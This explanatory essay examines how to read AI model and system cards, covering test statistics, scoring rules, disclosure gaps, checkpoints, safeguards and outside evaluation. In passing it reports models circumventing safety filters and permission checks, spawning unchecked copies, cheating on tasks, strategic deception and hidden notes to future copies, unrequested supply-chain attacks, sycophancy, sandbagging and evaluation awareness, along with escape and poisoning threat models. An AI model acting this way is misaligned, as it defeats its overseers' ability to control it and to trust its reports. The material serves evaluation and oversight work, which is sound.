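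Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases of the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, or starting copies of itself with such checks disabled. These made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. At a rate of exactly 0.01%, a test with 300 trials would have about a 97% chance of finding no cases, but a million outputs would include about 100.

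The formula assumes independent trials, and safety tests often violate this assumption. Suppose testers run 30 prompts ten times each and see no failures in 300 runs. If the model always gives much the same answer to the same prompt, they have learned little more than they would from 30 runs, for which the bound is 9.5%. A card therefore needs to give the number of different prompts as well as the number of runs.

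A larger problem is that the bound applies only to requests like those in the test, which are not a random sample of use. Testers write prompts to be harmful or tricky, while most people ask for help with ordinary tasks such as emails or spreadsheets. If one in a thousand real requests resembles the test prompts, a million requests include 1,000 such requests, and a 1% failure rate means 10 failures instead of 10,000.

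A test result can also understate the risk, because an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random either and will keep rewording a request until something works. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. A clever attacker could do better by learning from each refusal or by using a method the testers never thought of. A zero-failure result is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve, though it is a reasonable guide to accidents among similar requests.

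### How a scoring rule can decide the result

Two testers can watch a model do the same things and publish different scores because they use different scoring rules. On Anthropic's factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, within the error bars, but a tester who counted only correct answers would have scored it higher than Mythos 5.

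Suppose the older model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines to answer the rest. The newer one answers 55 correctly and 27 incorrectly. The newer model scores higher if only correct answers count, but the older model scores higher, 30 to 28, if wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones. The better scoring rule depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

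METR's results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol varied far more. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating.

A model might complete three of ten long tasks honestly, get the required result on four by exploiting a flaw in the test, and fail the other three. Its success rate would be 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard the runs with cheating (three successes out of six), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Since a time horizon depends on the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, this choice can change it substantially, especially when a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks.

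The right way to score runs in which the model cheated depends on the reader's purpose. An employer who needs work done honestly should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do to a computer system might count it as a skill, because finding an unintended way to reach a goal is much of what an intruder does. Discarding the runs is harder to defend, since the remaining ones may be from tasks on which cheating was difficult. If a card gives the result under each scoring rule, readers can choose the one that fits their purpose.

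### How much detail developers publish

In *EVALUATION CARDS*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined how often published results come with the information a reader needs. They reviewed 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to derive a list of what to report at each stage of a test, from design to maintenance. They then built a tool that gathers results from existing databases and marks what is missing. The tool covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results.

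The tool also traces each score to the exact test that produced it. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the set. Another developer could publish a much lower "MATH" score from the full set even if its model were no worse.

At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. These settings include the prompt template, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported the same kind of result, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none.

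Independent checks were also rare, with only one party reporting a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. When several organizations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. People may choose to repeat results they already doubt, and different settings can explain a difference, so this figure doesn't show that half of all published scores are wrong. But it is a good reason to be cautious about a score that nobody else has reproduced.

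The tool relies on what software can extract. The median benchmark had documentation for only 10.7% of the fields the tool looks for, but some of the missing information may be in long documents that the databases do not fully cover. The figures therefore probably overstate how much developers leave out of their cards, though they are a fair measure of how hard the information is to find.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) instead examined whether a developer covers a subject at all. It assigned 100 points across eight sections, including 25 for safety evaluation, 20 for critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 15 for training data. For each subject, an automated system searches the web for a model's public documentation. Three language models then label the coverage as detailed, merely mentioned or absent, by majority vote. Scoring 50 models this way cost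 less than $3 in total.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers were below 60%. The largest losses were on deception (148 points across all models), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these subjects is worth 4 points, so 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each. Documentation of deception therefore lost almost three-quarters of the available points.

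The researchers also compared recent documents from five developers and found very different emphases:

- Google's material on Gemini 3 had detailed sections on training data, architecture, sustainability and safety.
- xAI concentrated on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks for Grok 4.1.
- Meta's Llama 4 documentation gave more space to environmental footprint, fine-tuning and safeguards.
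- OpenAI had the most extensive safety evaluations, for GPT-5, including tests by several outside organizations.
- Anthropic reported in the finest detail on Claude 4.5 as a system, with sections on agents, attempts to cheat in training and the model's own welfare.

Cards are difficult to compare when developers report on different things. If one developer reports on deception and another on energy use, a buyer cannot tell which model is less deceptive.

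Mamirov and colleagues read 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias, though often only in general terms. The cards used 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information. Even a reader who knows what to look for may therefore have trouble finding it.

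The Atlas scores are best read as a measure of coverage. A developer can earn full points by describing a poor test in detail, but not by running an excellent test and publishing a single sentence about it. The weights are also a matter of judgment. Results from red teaming are worth 1 point, while the model's version number is worth 2. The three language models that assign the labels can also make the same mistakes, which a majority vote would not correct.

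### Withholding details of hazardous tests

Developers leave some details out of a card deliberately. A good test question about growing a dangerous pathogen, together with its full-mark answer, is itself instruction in how to do it. A list of the steps where a model fails would show an attacker where to seek other help, and a list of prompts that got past the safeguards would be worse. Publication can also spoil a test, because the questions and answers may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. A developer that wants to compare its models over several years therefore has reason to keep even harmless questions private.

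The drawback of secrecy is that it protects weak tests as well as dangerous information. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz complained that Google's overview for Gemini 3 Pro kept mentioning tests that the company had learned a lot from, but withheld the results. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 did the same in several places despite being about 150 pages long, and he responded, "I get it, but damn it."

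Most of what a reader needs carries little of this danger. A developer can publish the number of questions, the attempts allowed for each, the grading method, the scores of human experts and the margin of error without revealing a single question. It can also publish a harmless sample question in the same format, and show the real questions to outside reviewers under a confidentiality agreement. The case for publishing the score itself is less clear, because a high score could attract people who want to misuse the model. But developers already publish verdicts such as Anthropic's on CB-1, which reveal much the same thing. Developers therefore can't easily justify leaving out the sample size or the human baseline on safety grounds, and a reader given only a verdict has to rely on the developer's judgment.

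## Which model was tested, in what settings and by whom

Even a well-documented score applies only to the system tested, which may differ from the one customers use. Testers may have used an earlier checkpoint, a separate variant of the model or different settings, or switched off safeguards that the product has.

### Earlier checkpoints

OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, reports tests of two checkpoints. OpenAI tested the released checkpoint for forbidden content, problems in the chain of thought and performance in other languages. Outside red teamers tested a "near-final" checkpoint, which OpenAI also used for its dangerous-capability evaluations. Later training brought small improvements in following instructions and formats, and OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied.

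This reasoning is more convincing for some tests than for others. A little extra training in following instructions probably won't teach a model much about pathogens. But an agent must write each command in the exact format its tools accept, and a model that often gets the format wrong may fail a hacking task it could otherwise complete. Rerunning a few of the agent tests on the released model would have shown whether the scores had changed.

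The gap mattered more for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Apollo Research, a group that studies deception by AI models, had tested an early snapshot in scenarios with strong conflicts between goals. The snapshot deceived people strategically much more often than earlier models did. It tried to write self-propagating worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that snapshot, even internally.

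Anthropic published this advice in the Opus 4 card. It attributed most of the behavior to the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts too readily, a flaw it had since reduced. Its own tests suggested that the final model deceived people about as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier release, but it did not ask Apollo to formally retest the model. Apollo's result is therefore good evidence about the snapshot, while the reassurance about the released model comes only from Anthropic.

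Giving testers more time can widen this gap. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day test before release. A practical answer is to do the slow work on an early checkpoint, then repeat a short set of tests on the final one.

Testing only the final checkpoint would miss other dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this problem, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also start running copies of itself inside the company, or try to corrupt the training of its successor, long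 before its release. Results from early checkpoints help people judge these internal risks, while customers need results from the model on sale. A card can serve both groups if it labels each result with the checkpoint tested.

### A variant under the same name

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and advertised its high position on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Maverick's score of 1417 put it in second place. But Meta had entered an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded Maverick got different weights.

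Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized, and they changed their rules. When they added the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd.

The o1 checkpoints were stages in the development of one product, whereas Meta had tuned this variant for a different purpose. A developer could similarly submit a variant with unusually strict refusal training for a safety test, and the result would be accurate for that variant but misleading about the product. A card can prevent this confusion by giving an exact version identifier for every result. Anyone can check that identifier against the files of an open-weight model, but users of a closed model have to trust that it is correct.

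### Test settings

Two tests of the same model can also produce very different scores. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

The foundation had used two harnesses, which are programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions. The Standard harness treats models from all developers alike. The Provider Adapter harness let Astra use OpenAI's own features for managing context, the record of earlier steps that a model can draw on. Context matters in a long puzzle because a player that loses track of what it has tried will repeat its mistakes.

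Someone comparing Astra with a competitor should use the 62.7% score, provided the competitor's score comes from the same harness. A customer who plans to use OpenAI's context features may learn more from the 99.9% score. Anyone who compared Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the Standard harness would credit Astra's weights with an advantage that came partly from the software.

For dangerous capabilities, the result from the stronger harness is usually more relevant, because a capable attacker can build a good harness too. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside testers at least the system prompt and a list of the model's tools and permissions. For a fuller test, they would add the sampling settings and, at the highest level, the harness design. Without this information, testers may not know whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because the system prompt contained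 an instruction to refuse.

### Testing without safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a pre-release version of Astra without OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are filters that look for hacking in requests and answers. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other systems depend on. Astra completed a simulated one in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, and the targets were outside the scope of its task.

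AISI's scenarios were not a sample of what customers do, and the public product has filters that the tested system lacked. The result therefore doesn't show that nearly a third of customers' hacking tasks will end this way, but the fact that the safeguards were off is not a reason to dismiss it.

Testing a model with its safeguards switched off, as in the CVE Rediscovery test, shows what the model itself can do or tends to do. Attackers sometimes get past filters, and a thief who stole the weights would not face them. Developers' own staff may also use a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. The unprotected model is the right one to test for all these cases.

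The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with EU law, takes a similar approach. According to Charnock and colleagues, signatories must give outside researchers who monitor a model after release access to the versions with the fewest safety measures and to those versions' chains of thought.

A customer still needs to know how much the safeguards reduce the risk. If OpenAI's classifiers stopped nine in ten of the attacks in AISI's scenarios, the rate would fall from 29.2% to about 2.9%. If they stopped half, it would fall to 14.6%. Both examples are hypothetical, and the real effect could be harder to calculate because a model might try another route when a step is blocked.

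A card that reports such a test should also state which safeguards were off and give the result of the same test with them on, so that readers can judge the product. It should say how well the safeguards worked when skilled people tried to get around them, and whether any customers receive the model with weaker ones. A developer can publish a filter's error rates without revealing the exact threshold at which it blocks a request, which would be more useful to an attacker.

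A card that contains only results from tests with safeguards on has the opposite weakness. Charnock and colleagues note that such results can make a system seem less dangerous than it would be if someone found a jailbreak after release.

### Changes after release

A developer can change a closed model at any time while keeping its name. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and the new version flattered users excessively and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. It later said that its standard tests and a trial with users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for excessive agreement. The GPT-4o card dates from August 2024 and does not describe this behavior.

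A new system prompt can change how a product behaves without any change to the weights. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, began to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt. The company then published its system prompts, which at least let outsiders see later changes.

New tools can create risks that a test of the model alone would not reveal. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that looks up a company's documents before answering. Its risk may depend mainly on who is allowed to read the document store, which data sources the assistant can reach and how long it keeps copies of earlier answers. If the assistant shows a salary file to the wrong employee, the cause may be a permission setting that no model evaluation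 covers.

The researchers, from the software company Red Hat, reviewed the system cards that developers were publishing and found several recurring gaps:

- Most cards focused on the model and omitted the surrounding components, such as servers, stored data and access controls.
- Cards had little or no information about where the training data came from or how the developer had cleaned it, so readers couldn't verify claims about it.
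- Few cards recorded failures in use, later changes or safety incidents that the developer had fixed.
- Developers used different headings, measures and categories of risk, mostly in PDFs and web pages that software could not easily compare.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a "Hazard-Aware System Card" that works more like a software change log. Each safety problem would get a number, as software vulnerabilities do, and the card would list the problems fixed in each version. In their example, users of an imaginary health chatbot discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard a number, strengthens a filter, changes the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card, which records the numbered hazard and both changes. A hospital using the chatbot could then see what had gone wrong and whether its own copy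 included the fix.

A log like this takes work to maintain, and engineers may see it as an obstacle. The researchers propose having software generate much of the card each time a developer builds a new version. That should work for version numbers and filter settings, but it's less likely to work for a newly discovered behavior, because someone first has to notice it and decide that it counts as a hazard. Developers would number their own hazards until a central body existed, which the researchers admit could cause duplicate numbers and confusion.

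Some developers amend their documents. When Anthropic corrected its Mythos Preview card in April 2026, it fixed errors in the text and did not record a change in the model. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. In the updated review, METR anticipated changes that Anthropic had not yet made to the public version, and it planned another update if the final wording materially affected its opinions.

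An outside review can become outdated along with the document it covers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when a key condition no longer holds. For example, a finding about an assistant without web access would lapse when the developer connected it to the web.

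### What outside testers can see

Outside testers can find problems that a developer overlooks, but how much they find depends on their access. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access based on what testers can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
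| 1 | Requests and answers, including the chain of thought; earlier checkpoints; a version without refusal training; filters on or off | System prompt, list of safeguards, topics excluded from training, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2 | Also fine-tuning on the testers' own data, the probabilities behind each word and the filters' responses | Also detailed methods for internal tests, and settings for tools and sampling | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
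| 3 | Also full access to the model's internal calculations and to the filters | Also full test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Cases where the release decision depends on the result |

An evaluator who can only send prompts can test only a tiny part of what users might type. Fine-tuning the model can bring out abilities that its usual training suppresses. Access to its internal computations may reveal hidden behavior that no ordinary prompt triggers. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this deepest kind of access on a closed model, although researchers had found it useful on open-weight models.

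The table's 20-business-day period comes from the EU Code of Practice, which treats it as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, including AISI and Apollo, had a week or less. METR had 10 business days, half the Code's period, for its capability tests of Opus 5.5. In a week, testers can run tools they already have and find obvious weaknesses. They usually can't design a new test or fix one that fails, so finding no problems in a week is weaker evidence than finding none in a month.

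One kind of access can partly make up for the lack of another. If testers can see the probability the model gave to each possible word, they need fewer runs to estimate how often it would give a particular answer. But more documents won't help much if testers don't have time to read them. Even a complete description of the training data may not reveal a hidden behavior that testers could find by examining the model's internal calculations.

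Developers have reasons to limit access, since an evaluator who works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another, and somebody could misuse a version of the model that lacks refusal training. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks with secure interfaces, on-site work, temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements, and that Level 2 was already feasible. They relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than the paper describes.

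### The outside report and the developer's summary

Outside testers may find something important and still be unable to publish it. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what becomes public, usually through contracts that few outsiders see. Someone who reads only the developer's paragraph about an outside test can't tell what the developer left out.

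When testers publish their own report, readers can compare it with the developer's summary. Without a report from Eleos AI Research, for example, readers could not have checked either version of Anthropic's summary in the Mythos Preview card.

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic published its argument about the danger from models that automate research, but redacted five passages. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that its reviewers saw those passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. Readers of both documents still can't check the redacted passages, but they know that an outside group has read them and where they affected its judgment.

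Between February 16 and March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn from a one-sentence statement like this whether redactions affected the result.

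### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices and systems, where it can study training, internal use and safety decisions as well as the finished model. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on September 12.

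The companies then negotiated over the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 22 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report on NDTV, says both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

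Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give METR employee-like access. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

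These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Readers therefore need to know the tier of any "independent evaluator" said to have examined a Claude model.

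Commercial ties are another concern. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture has more to lose from a critical report than a nonprofit that pays its own costs, though it may still do careful work.

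OpenAI named four assessors on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
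| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; the monitors that should catch such behavior | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access; agreement on the monitor assessment still preliminary |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI described the access as "deep" and said it included discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work. Those discussions may be limited under the terms Apollo describes. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak with, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

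Apollo secured some protection for its reporting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

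Critics objected that this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, but concluded that the terms did not meet the September commitment.

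He is right on the published terms. An employee doesn't usually need the company's permission to talk to a colleague. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the access both companies promised, although Anthropic's other evaluators have much less access.

Outside researchers also need enough time with their access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at first had two days on site and eventually six. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

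Apollo's four months should allow more careful work. But OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so prospective buyers will still need separate tests of the version on sale.

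## From test results to a statement of residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. It depends on the model, who uses it, what work they give it and how closely people monitor it, so it can rise even when the model's test scores stay the same. A model that scores high on hacking tests may pose little residual risk if only a few trusted security teams can use it. Anthropic has written that severe harm would be "highly plausible" if people routinely let AI models do important technical work with very little oversight, and that the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

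### The argument behind "low"

A card may state its conclusion by comparing the model with an earlier one. Anthropic had judged Claude Fable 5 to pose "very low" alignment risk (the danger that a model will act against the intentions of its developer or users). In its card for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the new model was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new concerning alignment properties. In May, it had compared Opus 4.8 with its most capable model in much the same way. With these comparisons, Anthropic does not have to write a new argument for every release, but any mistake in its judgment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

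Anthropic gives the longer argument in its risk reports. It published the first, *Risk Report* (2026), in February and another on August 14. The 186-page August report examines three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz goes through its claims one at a time in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

For misalignment, Anthropic considers known misbehavior, unknown misbehavior that runs through most of what a model does, and unknown misbehavior that appears only in certain contexts. The risk from each is a product:

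risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Mowshowitz accepts this method of accounting but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities. Errors in the quantities also multiply. Suppose a developer puts the probability of some misbehavior at 2% and expects 5% of the harm to get past its safeguards, leaving a risk of 0.1% of the full harm. If both estimates are three times too low, the risk is 0.9%, nine times as high. Both may well be too low at once, since a model that can hide its intentions from testers might also hide them from monitors. Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong abilities of this kind.

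For a developer to get from test results to "the remaining risk is low", it needs five premises:

1. The tests cover the main routes to serious harm.
2. The testers elicited the model's full ability.
3. The model acts in tests as it does in use.
4. The safeguards hold against the ability that remains.
5. The developer fixed the standard for "low" before it saw the results.

If one of these is false, the risk may still be low, but the test results would no longer be a good reason to think so.

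### Whether the tests cover the routes to harm

Developers want to know whether a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. Written biology tests measure knowledge and performance on short computer tasks, but a real attempt also takes weeks of hands-on work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. For eight weeks, participants worked in a laboratory without guidance on tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence.

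Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models. In a pooled analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

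Language models had already outperformed experts on some written tests of laboratory procedures. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may get less from the models because they don't know what to ask and can't recognize a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model.

A written test is better for ruling out a danger than for establishing one. A model that can't explain a procedure probably can't guide a beginner through it, but a beginner may still fail with a perfect explanation. Once models outperform experts on such tests, a developer needs other evidence to call the risk low.

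This trial can't provide that evidence for current models. Its participants used models from mid-2025 and got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. They also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made a real attempt harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also provides little evidence about trained scientists, who could make better use of a model's advice.

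A test can also cover the right subject but measure the wrong thing. Anthropic made this point in a post on November 13, 2026: "[A] safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it" (quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). A model that refuses every question about suicide, for example, would do well on a test of refusals but fail a person in crisis who needed support.

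Tests that ask single questions can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a user who asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative. Each request looks innocent, but together they reveal a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another model play the user, so that the conversation can develop, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate.

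Developers have known about such problems for years. In *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023), Anthropic wrote that many existing tests were of limited use as indicators of capability or safety. Following the new advice would make cards more informative about dangers developers already test for, but it wouldn't reveal dangers nobody has thought of.

Anthropic's August risk report lists eight ways a misaligned model might contribute to a catastrophe, such as undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of later models or copying itself out of the company. Anthropic considers its analysis of threats sufficient. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but objects that handling eight foreseen dangers is little evidence of how well you would handle an unexpected one. He also thinks it odd to leave cyberattacks out of the main dangers, although he understands the argument that they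 are not catastrophic enough on their own.

### Whether testers brought out the full ability

A model may fail a task because its testers gave it poor instructions or stopped too early. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), discusses experiments that Opus 5 failed, including a 24-hour, $10,000 study in which it sat idle for eight hours. He argues that no smart user would have let this happen without trying to fix it, and that better instructions could have compensated for the model's weaknesses.

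How much this objection matters depends on the danger. A criminal who wants help with an attack will step in when the model stalls, so a test of misuse should let a skilled person do the same. If the worry is that a model could carry out a long project without human help, idling for eight hours is a real weakness. But a better prompt might fix it soon after release, so readers still need to know how hard the testers tried to do so.

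Using a model more doesn't guarantee better elicitation. In the biology trial, people who used the language models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues suggest that getting useful help may take more skill than people gained from their four-hour training course. Skilled attackers might therefore have done better with the same models.

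Testers face a different problem when a model reaches the top of a test, because better elicitation can no longer raise its score. In the August report, Anthropic described Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its "most concrete task-based evaluations" no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

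Some measures still show differences between models. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Outsiders will find Anthropic's other measure, the pace of its own research, much harder to check than a test score.

### Whether a model acts in tests as it does in use

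Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic said in its August report that models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe (Kumari, *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*). A model could then behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. It could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly, on a dangerous-capability test, either because a person told it to or to improve its chances of release.

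A passed alignment test could be much weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognize the test. Suppose we think there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and that a harmless model passes the test 95% of the time. If a dangerous model would pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers our estimate from 5% to about 1.1%. But if a dangerous model can recognize the test and would pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers it only to about 4.7%. Mowshowitz similarly argues that evaluation awareness undermines alignment tests much more if the model really is dangerously misaligned.

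Outside reviewers have raised this problem with Anthropic before. METR (2026) reviewed the company's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed with Anthropic overall, but warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment assessment. METR knew of some low-severity misbehavior that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, was unsure whether current assessment techniques alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year later.

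Anthropic has responded by making its tests more realistic, for example by basing scenarios on records of real work inside the company. It accepts that its measures of evaluation awareness are imperfect, so it also monitors models in use. Its experience with Mythos Preview supports using both methods. Anthropic spent 24 hours testing the model's alignment before letting staff use it as an agent. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's summary of part of the model's card, reports that the most concerning behavior emerged only later, when Anthropic monitored the model's internal use.

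Monitoring has weaknesses too. According to Kumari, Anthropic said that its models may understand its oversight better than its researchers believe, which would reduce confidence that the models can't exploit gaps in monitoring.

### Whether the safeguards hold

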